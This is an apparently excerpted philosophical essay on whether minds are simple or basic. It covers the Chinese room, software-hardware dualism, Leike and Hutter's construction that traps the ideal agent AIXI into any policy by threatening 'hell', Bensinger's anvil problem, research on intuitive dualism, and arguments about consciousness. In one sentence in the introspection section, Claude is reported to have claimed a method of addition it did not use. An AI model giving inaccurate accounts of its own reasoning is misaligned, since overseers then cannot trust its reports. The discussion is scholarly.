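Searle, the best-known of these critics, wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate it, you will probably say no, although the story doesn't tell you. Schank's program could give answers like this because it contained general information about restaurants.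 Some researchers thought such programs literally understood the stories.

Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to pass back, and he can follow them by looking only at the symbols' shapes. After enough practice, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer would do if the rules were its program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

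The usual answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This response assumes that a person understands whatever a system inside him understands. Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected that powerful systems often run on weaker ones. A computer's circuits may be unable to sort a list, for example, although a program running on them can. If you asked the man in English whether he knew Chinese, he would say no, but if you asked in Chinese, he would hand back symbols meaning yes.

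Dennett defended the systems reply in a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, where he also admitted that he and Douglas Hofstadter had misquoted Searle's "bits of paper" as "a few slips of paper". Both phrases greatly understate the work involved. GPT-3 does about 350 billion multiplications and additions for each word, or part of a word, that it produces. At one per second, a man would need about 11,000 years per word. It is hard to know what would be true of someone who could memorise and carry out such a procedure, so our sense that nothing in him would understand Chinese is weak evidence.

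Still, nobody has proved that the system understands. Searle's argument concerns intentionality, the way mental states are about things, as a belief can be about hamburgers. He grants that his adding machine can calculate and denies only that its symbols mean anything to it. So even if he is right, ordinary parts can produce the abilities that Alexander discusses.

### Does the brain matter?

Near the end of the paper, Searle argues that people who hope to create minds by writing programs accept a form of dualism. The same program can run on many kinds of machine, and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had explained how to build one from small stones and a roll of toilet paper. If a mind is a program, then the stones and paper could have one, and so could water pipes or even a soul. Searle thinks this view makes sense only if you assume that "where the mind is concerned, the brain doesn't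 matter".

John Searle admits that thinking of the mind as software isn't Descartes's view, because it doesn't involve two kinds of substance. But he calls it Cartesian because it says that what is mental about the mind has no essential connection with the actual properties of the brain. He expects thinking to depend on biochemistry as much as lactation and photosynthesis do, and nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk.

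Searle later made the point more technically, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. He wrote that we can say what it is for two machines to run the same program "independently of any specific physical realization". The same is true of many ordinary things. You can say what a chess set is without mentioning wood or plastic, but every chess set is made of some material.

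Functionalists can therefore reply that Searle has run together two claims:

- A mind doesn't need any one particular kind of machinery.
- A mind doesn't need any machinery at all.

Functionalists accept the first claim and can reject the second, whereas Descartes accepted both. Functionalism alone doesn't rule out souls, but a functionalist who is also a physicalist can rule them out.

The material can also matter a great deal in practice. You can't play chess with pieces made of smoke, because they won't stay where you put them. Dennett argued in 1987 that perhaps only something very like organic tissue could run a human mind, because a mind has to keep up with events. A computer made of stones and toilet paper would be too slow to recognize an oncoming car before it hit.

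Searle doesn't think a mind needs human nerve cells. He says other kinds of chemistry might produce one if they had the same causal powers as the brain. So he and the functionalists agree that different materials could support a mind, but disagree about which properties those materials need. Functionalists say the right organisation is enough. Searle disagrees, but he doesn't identify which causal powers would be enough.

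Searle's comparison with lactation assumes that thinking is more like making milk than doing sums. A simulated calculator gives correct answers that are as useful as a real calculator's, whereas a simulated cow produces no milk that anyone can drink. Much of what we call cognition seems to be like calculation in this respect. Pain may not be, and understanding is harder to classify.

The roboticist Oliver Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, both believes that intelligence is computation and objects to dualism. He sees a "shadow" of dualism in the way some researchers contrast the intelligence of the brain with that of the body, or call only some forms of intelligence "embodied". He points out that a thought is a change in a network of nerve cells and a digital calculation is a change in etched circuitry, so both are physical. The brain is also part of the body, and the eye begins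 to process an image before sending any signals to the brain.

### Software needs an interpreter

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, criticises the idea of a software mind in a more mathematical way. He calls his target "computational dualism", but Alexander uses the same phrase for something else, so "software-hardware dualism" is a clearer name. The argument goes roughly like this:

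1. A program, f₁, does nothing until something runs it.
2. An interpreter, f₂, turns the program into behaviour, f₂(f₁).
3. The world, f₃, determines what that behaviour achieves, so the result is f₃(f₂(f₁)).
4. With a different interpreter, the same program may achieve something else.
5. Therefore f₁ has no definite level of performance by itself.

Suppose a robot's charger is two steps ahead of it and one step to the left, and its program is 1101. On one machine, 1 means "step forward" and 0 means "turn left", so the robot reaches the charger. On another machine the meanings are swapped, so the robot turns left twice, steps away from the charger and turns left again. It makes no sense to ask how good 1101 is at finding chargers without saying which machine will run it.

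Bennett compares the interpreter to the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain where Descartes thought the mind and body interacted. He adds that software is just a configuration of hardware. If two computers are alike down to every stored bit, they have the same software.

All of this seems correct, but it doesn't show that people who talk about intelligent software are dualists. A key can't open anything without a lock, yet locksmiths can discuss keys without thinking that keys work by themselves. When engineers call a program intelligent, they usually mean that it behaves intelligently on the machines it was written for. That claim is about f₂(f₁), and it can be as objective as any other claim about a physical system.

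### An agent that fears hell

Bennett also relies on a theorem about AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which weights hypotheses by the length of their programs on a reference machine. For an ideal reasoner that only predicts, choosing a different machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such bound holds for AIXI, which also acts.

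A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. For any policy a computer could follow, however silly, Leike and Hutter show how to construct a reference machine that makes AIXI stick to it, provided AIXI expects the policy to keep earning more than a small reward, ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε can be as close to zero as you like.

The construction works by threatening the agent. It gives a lot of weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward for ever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this punishment hell. If ε is 0.05, the threatening environment gets 20 times as much weight as the ordinary mixture of possibilities, so its probability is 20/21, or about 95 per cent. While the agent obeys, it sees exactly what it would have seen without the threat, so this figure never changes. Even if disobedience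 would bring the maximum reward of 1 whenever the threat was empty, the agent's expected reward for disobeying would be only

(20/21) × 0 + (1/21) × 1 ≈ 0.048

AIXI therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.05 from obeying.

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. A policy that gets one digit in three right earns 1/3 on average. This is well above 0.05, so the threat can keep AIXI following the policy forever, although it could average 1/2 by tossing a coin. The threat fails if AIXI takes only the next reward into account, because later punishment then has no effect on its choice.

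Leike and Hutter call such reference machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A short translator between the machines doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. With ε at 0.05, the bad machine needs only five extra bits to imitate the original.

This also affects the argument that an extremely capable agent might have a short description. AIXI's formula is short, but it describes a capable agent only if the reference machine is suitable, so a full description must also specify the machine. A suitable machine may have a short description too, in which case the argument could still hold.

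Bennett takes the theorem to confirm that software has no intelligence of its own. The theorem does refute the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent whatever the reference machine. But the reference machine determines the agent's initial probabilities, which are part of how the agent reasons, and is not the hardware that runs it. An agent with this fear of hell would go on obeying if you moved it to a different chip and ran the same calculation. Leike and Hutter say that other agents that learn by updating probabilities have the same weakness, so a creature with a biological brain and the same initial beliefs could presumably get stuck too.

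Thompson sampling, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions, can help. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Eventually it is likely to disobey and find out whether the threat was real. However, exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent that explores enough to overcome any reference machine, but it has to take actions that it knows will probably go very badly.

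### Ruling out as little as possible

Bennett wants a measure of intelligence that doesn't depend on how an interpreter reads a program. He replaces f₃(f₂(f₁)) with f₂(f₃(f₁)). The laws of nature, f₂, now run the whole environment, f₃, and the mind, f₁, is part of that environment. This is a version of enactivism, which holds that mind, body and surroundings are inseparable. On this view, if you work out a long multiplication on paper, the pencil and paper are part of your thinking.

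He starts with a set of possible states of the world and treats a fact as the set of states in which it is true. Each body or machine can deal with only some facts, which make up its vocabulary. A task consists of situations and the correct responses to them, and a policy is a statement in the vocabulary that restricts the responses.

Several policies usually fit the examples a learner has seen. Solomonoff's method favours those with the shortest descriptions. Bennett would choose the "weakest" of them, the one that rules out the least because it is compatible with the largest number of more detailed statements.

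This idea is attractive partly because weakness depends on what a policy does, not on how it is written. Lewis showed that any theory can be short in a suitable language, and Bennett (2025), in *How to Build Conscious Machines*, argues similarly that all policies can take equally simple forms. He also reports experiments in which the weakest policies generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the simplest.

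Bennett claims that the weakest policy is the most likely to work in new situations if all tasks are equally probable. Whether this is true seems to depend on what counts as working. Suppose a machine has learned that when light 1 comes on, it should press the green button and not the red one. It has never seen light 2. The right response to light 2 is equally likely to be green only, red only, either or neither. A narrow policy allows only green for light 2, and a weak policy allows both buttons.

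| A policy works if it allows | Narrow policy works in | Weak policy works in |
|---|---|---|
| every right response | 2 cases out of 4 | 4 cases out of 4 |
| exactly the right responses | 1 case out of 4 | 1 case out of 4 |

By the first standard the weak policy is better, but only because it allows everything, which gives the machine no guidance. Bennett's 2024 definition of a correct policy uses the second standard, by which the weak policy has no advantage. The same is true for larger tasks, because for any set of situations, each policy is exactly right for only one set of correct responses. Bennett cites an earlier paper for his proof, but the conclusion doesn't seem to follow from this definition when tasks are equally probable. If weak policies do better in experiments, it may be because the tasks there have some structure.

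The assumption that all tasks are equally probable is also doubtful. Bennett makes it because he thinks anything else would mean the environment "prefers" some goals. But some tasks can be more common without the environment preferring anything. Animals need to find water much more often than they need to arrange pebbles in a particular pattern. What counts as a single task also depends on the vocabulary, so two vocabularies can spread the probability differently, much as making all side lengths of a cube equally likely makes some volumes more likely than others.

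The vocabulary therefore plays part of the role that the reference machine played before. Bennett can reply that a vocabulary is a physical fact about a body, while a theorist is free to choose a reference machine. That is an improvement. But he claims the weakest policy is best only when the vocabulary is fixed, and he accepts that no finite system could reach the limit he derives for the best combination of vocabulary and policy.

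Bennett also concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer, but more limited, than people have supposed. This needs much more argument, because a limit on how efficiently anything can learn is reassuring only if the limit is fairly low, and he doesn't show that it is anywhere near human ability.

### The anvil

In 2014, Rob Bensinger, who writes about artificial intelligence, made a related but independent criticism. He calls a model of an agent Cartesian if it treats the agent as separate from the physical universe. In AIXI, for example, the agent and its surroundings can affect each other only through the actions it sends out and the observations and rewards it receives. A real robot is a physical object, so its surroundings can also change or destroy the parts that do its thinking.

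Suppose a robot of this kind is considering whether to drop an anvil on its own head. Each of its hypotheses is a program that predicts what it will observe after each action. Some may predict that it will see nothing afterward, and others that it will see clearly. But in all of them, the robot's reasoning happens outside the world they describe. None can represent the anvil crushing the circuits that do the reasoning, so the robot may see no special reason to avoid dropping it.

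Leike and Hutter note, however, that in some of AIXI's possible environments the observations stop, and that this could represent the agent's death. But it doesn't represent a blow that changes the agent's goals or damages its memory while leaving it running. A robot might also learn from small knocks that damage tends to reduce its rewards. People seem to start out with a fairly dualistic picture of themselves, yet they learn that a drug can alter their thoughts. But a robot can't learn from its own destruction, and its programmers may not foresee every danger.

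Bensinger proposes giving the agent hypotheses about a world in which it is a physical part. Like Bennett's proposal, this puts the mind inside the environment, but it doesn't require giving up the idea of software minds, because a program can include a description of the computer that runs it and of what would happen if somebody smashed that computer. The fault doesn't depend on the programmers' own beliefs, since a convinced physicalist could build a robot that makes this mistake.

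### Who is the dualist?

Searle and Bennett agree with Alexander that a mind can't be independent of the mechanism that does its thinking. Alexander accuses dualists such as Adelstein of believing that it can, while Searle and Bennett accuse people who build artificial minds or explain human ones as programs, most of whom don't believe in souls.

Alexander could easily be one of these critics' targets. He says that AIs compute much as the brain does, with no exotic ingredient, and calls this evidence "direct and fatal" to the theory that the brain is only a receiver for the soul. Searle would deny that AIs understand anything. Bennett could object to measuring a mind by the size of a file, because a file does nothing without a program to read it and a machine to run that program. But if Alexander counted the program and the machine too, his estimate of the information in a mind would go up,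 which would make an unlimited mind look even less simple.

Searle thinks that machines lack real understanding because they lack the right physical causes. If understanding depends on biochemistry in the way that lactation does, a mind without a body is harder to believe in than it would be if functionalism were true. This makes his argument awkward for a theist who might hope to use it to show that real understanding needs something a machine can't have.

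## Why does a mind seem simple to the person who has one?

Dualists and physicalists agree that a human brain is enormously complicated. Yet "a mind without limits" sounds like a small thing to assume, even to many people who don't believe in one. Some critics think this is because we use our own brains to understand other minds and don't notice how much work our brains do.

### Hidden work

An angry thunder god sounds simple because listeners already have the brain circuits for anger. To help readers notice such circuits, Yudkowsky suggests in *Occam's Razor* that they imagine explaining to aliens with no sense of humour why a television comedy is funny. A human friend would just laugh, because the friend already has whatever the aliens lack. A mind's complexity is also harder to see than that of the Taj Mahal, Alexander's example, because anyone can go and count the building's bricks.

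We also seem to predict other people partly by using ourselves as models. To guess how a friend will feel when an airline cancels her flight, you can imagine being at the gate yourself, without needing a theory of disappointment. Psychologists disagree about how much of our understanding of others works this way, but to the extent that it does, our own brains produce most of the prediction.

People can easily overlook what they supply themselves. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap out the rhythms of well-known songs on a table. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half the songs, but the listeners recognised only 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and found it hard to imagine hearing only knocks. Someone who says "a mind without limits" may similarly be supplying meaning that the words don't convey.

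In terms of description length, the feeling that minds are simple may reflect

K(another mind | your own brain) and not K(another mind)

The first quantity is fairly small, and it is sensible to use it when predicting what your neighbour will do. But someone proposing what existed before brains has to use the second.

Even experts have underestimated minds. In 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT planned to have a group of students build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Researchers needed several more decades to get computers to recognise ordinary objects reliably. Seeing takes us so little effort that we find it hard to believe how much work it involves.

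In *Religious Ontologies and the Bounds of Sense*, Boyer writes that from early childhood people explain behaviour by hidden beliefs and intentions, mostly without being aware of the principles they use. This lets a storyteller leave a lot out, as his examples of religious ideas show. Uduk-speaking people in Sudan say that ebony trees overhear human secrets, including grumbling about debts, and that diviners can learn these secrets by burning an ebony stick. Once we hear that a tree listens, we assume that it also remembers what it heard and understands what a debt is, without anyone having to say so.

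### One alien or thousands of Frenchmen

Alexander thinks people are bad at judging simplicity, and imagines a theory that an alien caused Napoleon's rise. If we judged theories by the number of individuals involved, we would prefer this one to the usual account, because it needs only one alien instead of thousands of Frenchmen.

People do seem to count causes when they choose between explanations. In experiments published in 2007, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo described an alien with two symptoms, which could come from one disease that causes both or from two separate diseases that cause one each. Nearly all volunteers preferred the single disease when they didn't know how common the diseases were. When they were told the frequencies, they took them into account but still needed disproportionately strong evidence to accept two diseases. Suppose 1 per cent of aliens have the disease that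 causes both symptoms, and 20 per cent have each of the others, independently. Then 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2) have both of the others, so two diseases are four times as likely as one. A person who still chooses the single disease is giving too much weight to simplicity.

In 2017 Michael Pacer and Lombrozo asked which causes people count when they judge how simple an explanation is. If one disease brings on another, the explanation contains two causes but leaves only one unexplained. Across four experiments, people's preferences depended on the number of unexplained causes, not the total number. By this standard a mind that nobody made is very simple, because it counts as one unexplained cause however much it knows.

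These experiments bear on God only indirectly. The volunteers learned nothing about each disease's internal complexity, so we can't tell whether they would have counted it against an explanation. They also didn't have to choose between a mind and something mindless. Rose comes closer to the subject in *Mentalizing Objects*, where he argues that people fall back on intentions and purposes even when thinking about events that involve no agent. But this concerns which explanations occur to us, and an explanation can come to mind easily without our judging it simple.

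A mind may not seem simple to everyone who has one. Nikkel (2015), in *The Dualistic, Discarnate Picture That Haunts the Cognitive Science of Religion*, cites Margaret Mead's 1932 study of Manus children, who grew up among adults who blamed spirits for storms and lost objects. Mead never saw a child do this. She collected about 32,000 of the children's drawings, and the children said that only six showed ghosts.

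### Are people natural dualists?

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks we are born with one way of understanding objects, which are solid and move when something pushes them, and another for understanding people, who move because they want things. In his view, we come to think of minds as separate from bodies because the two ways of understanding don't fit together well. *Does the body survive death* (Watson-Jones, 2016) quotes him as saying of our bodies that "we feel as if we occupy them".

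To test this, Berent (2023), in *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*, asked 240 people to imagine an exact replica of someone's body and say which of the person's traits it would have. They thought the replica was less likely to have the person's knowledge and beliefs than the person's emotions and ways of moving. People who were better at working out what characters in short stories believed also tended to give more dualist answers, as Bloom's theory would suggest. But the correlation was only 0.24, so one score accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other.

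Berent, Boccagno and Hooley (2026), in *Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions*, used the same task with 99 young adults and also asked which traits would survive death. They again treated thoughts as less tied to the body than emotions and actions. Overall, though, the participants expected more of a person's mind to appear in the replica than in the afterlife, as a physicalist would. Some people may also have pictured the replica as something like a clone that would have to learn things for itself, although the instructions said that it preserved every aspect of the brain.

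Berent and Sansiveri (2025), in *Are You a Closet Dualist*, tried to detect attitudes that people might not admit to. In three of their five experiments, with 32, 60 and 80 participants, people saw a word such as "idea" or "brick" on a screen with a pair of labels, such as "mind" and "airy", and had to decide quickly whether the word fitted either label. They did better when "mind" was paired with "airy" than with "solid", and the reverse was generally true for "body".

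The same pattern appeared among people who rejected dualism when asked directly. Berent and Sansiveri call the 16 such people in one experiment "staunch" physicalists, which seems too strong. On a scale from 1 (most physicalist) to 5 (most dualist), with 3 as neutral, they averaged 2.65 on statements about mind and body. The corresponding 28 people in the next experiment averaged 2.77. It is also unclear whether the task measures dualism. The words for minds were abstract, like "belief" and "opinion", while the words for bodies were concrete, like "toe". People would probably also match "Tuesday" with smoke rather than bricks, so the task may be measuring how abstract a word is.

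### God inside a boulder

If people naturally think of minds as separate from bodies, they should find it easy to think about a God who has no body. In *The Embodied God*, Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues (2019) tested this by asking Christians to judge, as quickly and accurately as they could, whether statements were true according to Christian teaching. Some statements, such as that God can occupy the space inside a church, were also true of an ordinary person. Others, such as that he can occupy the space inside a boulder, were true only of God.

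In the main experiment, 127 people were slower and less accurate on statements where Christian teaching conflicted with what is true of ordinary people. A repeat with 19 students measured only accuracy, which fell from about 95 to 90 per cent for statements about God's physical nature. Barlev and colleagues found similar effects in 219 people for statements about Jesus and the Holy Spirit. The disadvantage disappeared when they replaced "God" with "my priest" for another 69 people, so awkward wording probably didn't cause it.

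People also had to reject the statement "God has beliefs that are false", which would be true of anyone else. The students' accuracy on statements about God's mind fell from about 97 to 88 per cent when religious teaching and intuition conflicted. This counts against the idea that we start with an unlimited mind and add limits. Our idea of a person seems to include the limits already, and even lifelong believers have to make an effort to remove them.

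Shtulman (2022) argues in *Religion as a Testing Ground for Cognitive Science* that belief in minds without bodies has to be learned. Children tend to attribute more human features, including eating and growing, to God than their parents do. In one comparison across cultures, Finnish adults attributed 22 per cent of the bodily features on a list to God, American adults 35 per cent and Hindu adults in India 60 per cent.

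The largest study gives both sides some support. In *Does she still love and feel hungry* (2023), Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues surveyed 10,195 people in 24 countries. According to *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, the participants read about a dead grandmother and answered questions such as whether she could still be hungry or still love someone. As Bloom would expect, people were more willing to say that mental states continued than that bodily ones did. But in most countries, the most common answer was that everything had stopped. Bloom's supporters can point to Chudek (2014), who found that Fijians with more Western education gave fewer dualist interpretations, so dualism there is unlikely to have come from the West.

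In *How to tell a dualist*, Berent suggests that people think of themselves as both an ethereal mind and a physical body, without reconciling the two views. This fits the mixed results fairly well, but a theory that allows both kinds of answer is also harder to refute.

The explanation of why minds seem simple doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right. Thinking of minds as insubstantial is different from thinking of them as simple, since air isn't solid but its behavior is still complex. Even a committed physicalist, when predicting what her brother will say at dinner, doesn't notice her own neurons any more than a dualist does.

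### What a debunking argument can do

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by explaining why people would hold it whether or not it was true. Here the argument is that minds would seem simple to us even if they were very complex, because the machinery is hidden. Suppose the chance that they would seem simple is 95 per cent if they are simple and 90 per cent if they are complex. Then

P(seem simple | are simple) / P(seem simple | are complex) = 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

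So the fact that minds seem simple should hardly change anyone's opinion, in either direction, about whether they are. If you find out that your bathroom scales always show 70 kilograms, you lose a reason to think you weigh 70 kilograms, but you haven't learned that you weigh something else.

The argument weakens Swinburne's case more than Adelstein's. If belief only seems primitive because we can't see how it works, Swinburne's preference for familiar properties is a poor guide to what is basic. Adelstein relies more on arguments for dualism and on the claim that removing a limit makes a theory simpler, and a critic has to answer those separately.

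A theist can also suggest that the critics, Alexander and Yudkowsky, think of a mind as a large file because they write a great deal about computers. That wouldn't show that they are wrong, and they can point to brains and working programs instead of relying on how things seem to them.

A natural tendency to believe in minds need not be a mistake. Nikkel notes that the psychologist Justin Barrett accepts much of the research on why religious belief comes easily to children, but thinks it fits the Calvinist idea that people have a built-in sense of God. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that explaining a belief refutes it. But even a reliable sense for detecting minds might be poor at judging how complex they are, because our ancestors gained a lot from knowing whether a stranger was angry and probably little from knowing how many nerve cells were involved.

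### Looking inward

A dualist may reply that we know our own minds directly, and that they appear simple perhaps because they have no parts. Descartes wrote in his *Meditations* that he could divide any body in thought, but could find no parts when he considered himself as a thinking thing.

But failing to notice parts in our minds doesn't show that there are none. A glass of water looks uniform, yet it contains trillions of trillions of molecules. Introspection would support the dualist only if it were good at revealing how our thinking works, and most of the evidence suggests it isn't.

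Many blind people can tell when they are approaching a wall, and some used to say that they felt it as a pressure on their faces. In 1944 Michael Supa and two colleagues at Cornell tested blind people and blindfolded sighted people. The participants could still detect the wall with their faces covered, but they walked into it when the researchers blocked their ears. Their brains had been comparing faint echoes, though the people who reported pressure were aware only of a simple feeling, which they wrongly located on their faces.

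People can also be wrong about their reasons. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of face photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and sometimes mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Claude made a similar mistake when it claimed to have carried the 1 but had added in another way.

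Introspection is more reliable in some cases. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they solve a problem. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 aloud might say "six times 24 is 144", then "thirty times 24 is 720", then "864". We have good reason to trust such a report, but it shows a series of separate steps rather than a simple mind, and it leaves out how the person remembered that six fours are 24.

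The dualist can still say that experience is different from water, because an experience is just as it seems. If you seem to be in pain, you are in pain. Illusionists about consciousness dispute even this, but the claim is much more plausible for pain than for thinking. Remembering a name can seem to take no work, even though a small stroke can make it impossible.

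## Does the case against a basic mind reach consciousness?

Even if Alexander is right that ordinary parts do all our thinking, experience might still be basic.

### Easy and hard problems

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) separates the easy problems of consciousness from the hard one. The easy problems include how a brain tells one stimulus from another, brings information together, focuses attention, controls behaviour and reports on its own states. He calls them easy because each is about how the brain does something, and finding the mechanism would fully explain it. He still thinks they will probably take a century or two of difficult work. The hard problem is why these processes come with experience. It seems that a brain could sort light by wavelength and say "red" without anything looking red to it.

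Chalmers illustrates the difference with two complaints. Someone who says, "You have explained how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, but not how it is a gene," has misunderstood the word "gene". But someone who says, "You have explained how the brain discriminates and reports colours, but not why it experiences them," doesn't seem to have misunderstood anything.

Although Chalmers is a dualist about experience, he expects cognition, including learning, memory and language, to have an ordinary explanation, as genes do.

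Chalmers applies the same test to scientific theories of consciousness. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain has a global workspace, which makes information available to many specialised processes at once. This might explain why we can talk about some of what our brains are doing and not the rest. Chalmers says we can still ask why having information in the workspace should feel like anything. He thinks quantum mechanics and chaos theory leave the question open too.

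Vitalists thought that chemistry could never explain life, and they were wrong, so people who doubt that the brain can explain experience may be wrong too. Chalmers replies that the vitalists doubted whether chemistry could perform certain functions, such as reproduction, and biochemists showed that it could. With experience, he says, nobody doubts that the brain can perform the functions. His reply works only if there is something to explain besides the functions, which some physicalists deny.

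### Zombies

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person, down to the last particle, and has no experiences. It winces and complains when it burns its hand, but nothing hurts. Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), uses zombies in an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. We can conceive of a world that is physically exactly like ours but contains no experience.
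2. If we can conceive of something, and no amount of careful thought would reveal a contradiction in it, then it is possible.
3. If a zombie world is possible, the physical facts don't fix the facts about experience.
4. Therefore physicalism is false.

The argument doesn't require that zombies could exist under our laws of nature, only that different laws could have allowed them.

Some physicalists reject the first premise. In *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) start with an organism that is attracted to some states and repelled by others, and suggest that it learns to recognise objects in order to anticipate what will attract or repel it. In their view, felt quality is what moves the organism to act, so nothing could do everything we do without feeling anything. Animals plausibly need such states, but bacteria also steer towards food, and needing the states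 doesn't show that any of them is felt. Bennett and colleagues say that experience also requires the organism to model its own actions, but a sceptic can ask why the model should feel like anything either.

More physicalists reject the second premise, because we can conceive of things that turn out to be impossible. In 1644 the French mathematician Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1 as a prime number. He saw no contradiction, but the number equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, so it could not have been prime. Chalmers can answer that enough careful thought reveals the contradiction.

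Water is a harder example for Chalmers. Water is H₂O, and the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that nothing else could have been water, yet an ancient Greek couldn't have worked this out by thought alone. Chalmers answers that a Greek who imagined water made of something else was really imagining a different liquid that looked and tasted the same, and such a liquid is possible. We can't redescribe the zombie world in this way, because a state that feels exactly like pain is pain.

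A physicalist can still insist that experiences are brain processes. Polger and Sufka describe the modest conclusion that our ability to imagine the brain without the experience shows a failure of explanation. Chalmers replies that if nobody can derive the links between brains and experiences from physics, a theory has to treat those links as basic in its explanations. An identity may not need explaining, though. Once you know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, you don't need a law to explain why they were always in the same place. But the physicalist still has to explain why the identity of experiences with brain processes is so hard to believe.

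### Mary and the tomato

The philosopher Frank Jackson offered another argument in 1982. In it, Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about seeing red.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns what it is like to see red.
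3. What she learns is a fact that she didn't know before.
4. Therefore some facts are not physical.

David Lewis rejected the third premise. He thought Mary gains abilities, such as imagining red and recognising it by sight, much as someone learning to ride a bicycle does. But Mary might also wonder whether tomatoes look the same to her neighbour. It seems she could be right or wrong about this, which suggests she has learned a fact as well.

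A more popular reply is that Mary finds a new way to think about a fact she already knew. Someone who has memorised a complete map of a city can still get lost in it. When they realise that they are at the station, they learn something, although nothing was missing from the map. On this account, people have phenomenal concepts, which they use to think about an experience by having or recalling it. Mary couldn't form such a concept of red while she was in her room. Once outside, she thinks about a brain state by being in it, whereas before she thought about the same state through a description. No reasoning leads from one concept to the other, so they would seem to concern two things even if there were only one. This would also explain why we can imagine zombies.

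Chalmers later asked whether zombies would have phenomenal concepts. If we can imagine zombies without them, then nobody has explained the concepts in physical terms. If zombies would have them too, then the concepts don't explain why we know about experience and zombies don't. Many physicalists answer that a creature with a brain exactly like ours would have experiences, and so would know just what we know, though by this stage each side is mostly repeating the view it started with.

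Jackson eventually gave up his conclusion and became a physicalist. He had accepted that experiences have no physical effects, but that would mean the look of the tomato isn't what makes Mary say she has learned something.

### Can a physical process be about anything?

While the zombie and scientist arguments concern experience, Plantinga's argument in *Against Materialism* (2006) concerns thinking. His example is the belief that Marcel Proust is a subtler writer than Louis L'Amour, who wrote Westerns.

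1. If materialism is true, this belief is an event or structure in someone's nervous system.
2. The belief has a content. It is about two writers, and it is true or false.
3. No physical event can have a content of this kind.
4. Therefore materialism is false.

If this argument succeeds, most of the case against a basic mind fails, because it would show that no arrangement of neurons could believe or infer anything. Plantinga supports the third premise by asking us to think about what we would find in the neurons. However closely we examine them, he says, we find their connections and rates of firing but nothing about Proust. He thinks we can see that neurons couldn't have content, much as we can see that the number seven couldn't weigh five pounds.

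He allows that physical things can carry information. Smoke indicates fire, and certain cells in a frog's brain respond when a fly passes. But smoke doesn't believe there is a fire. A sentence on a computer disk has content, but only because people who already have thoughts use it in a certain way. A belief can't get its content from a user like this, because we would then have to explain the content of the user's beliefs too.

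Smoke can't be mistaken, so the missing ingredient may have something to do with error. A frog will also snap at a small pellet moved past it. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan say that the frog's cells then misrepresent the pellet, because natural selection preserved those cells for leading frogs to food. Other animals can use such states to plan. In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded from cells in rats' brains that each fire at a particular place. Before a rat set off for a remembered goal, the cells often fired in the order of the places along its upcoming route. Nobody assigned these cells a meaning, but their activity corresponds to a path the rat hasn't yet walked and helps us predict where it will go.

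This is much simpler than an opinion about Proust, and it is unclear whether the frog's cells represent flies, food or any small dark moving thing. But the third premise rules out any physical content, and Plantinga's evidence is that such content seems impossible when he considers neurons. Leibniz's visitor had a similar impression when he looked at the wheels of the mill, and he would also have failed to see addition if the wheels had been adding numbers.

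Peter van Inwagen, a Christian philosopher who believes that people are material, objects that a thinking soul is just as mysterious as a thinking brain. Plantinga answers that a soul has no parts, so there is no question of how its parts produce a thought. On his view, a soul's thinking is basic, like an electron's charge. But every electron has the same charge, while a person has thousands of beliefs, which change from day to day and follow from one another. A soul would have to be in a different state for each set of beliefs, and something about those states would have to make one belief about Proust and another about lunch. Calling thought basic leaves this structure unexplained.

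Some philosophers suspect that thoughts are about things only because of how they feel to the thinker. If these philosophers are right, a gap in our explanation of experience would also be a gap in our explanation of belief, and Alexander couldn't separate experience from belief as neatly as he does.

### Laws for experience

Chalmers suggests two principles that his basic laws linking brains and experiences should respect.

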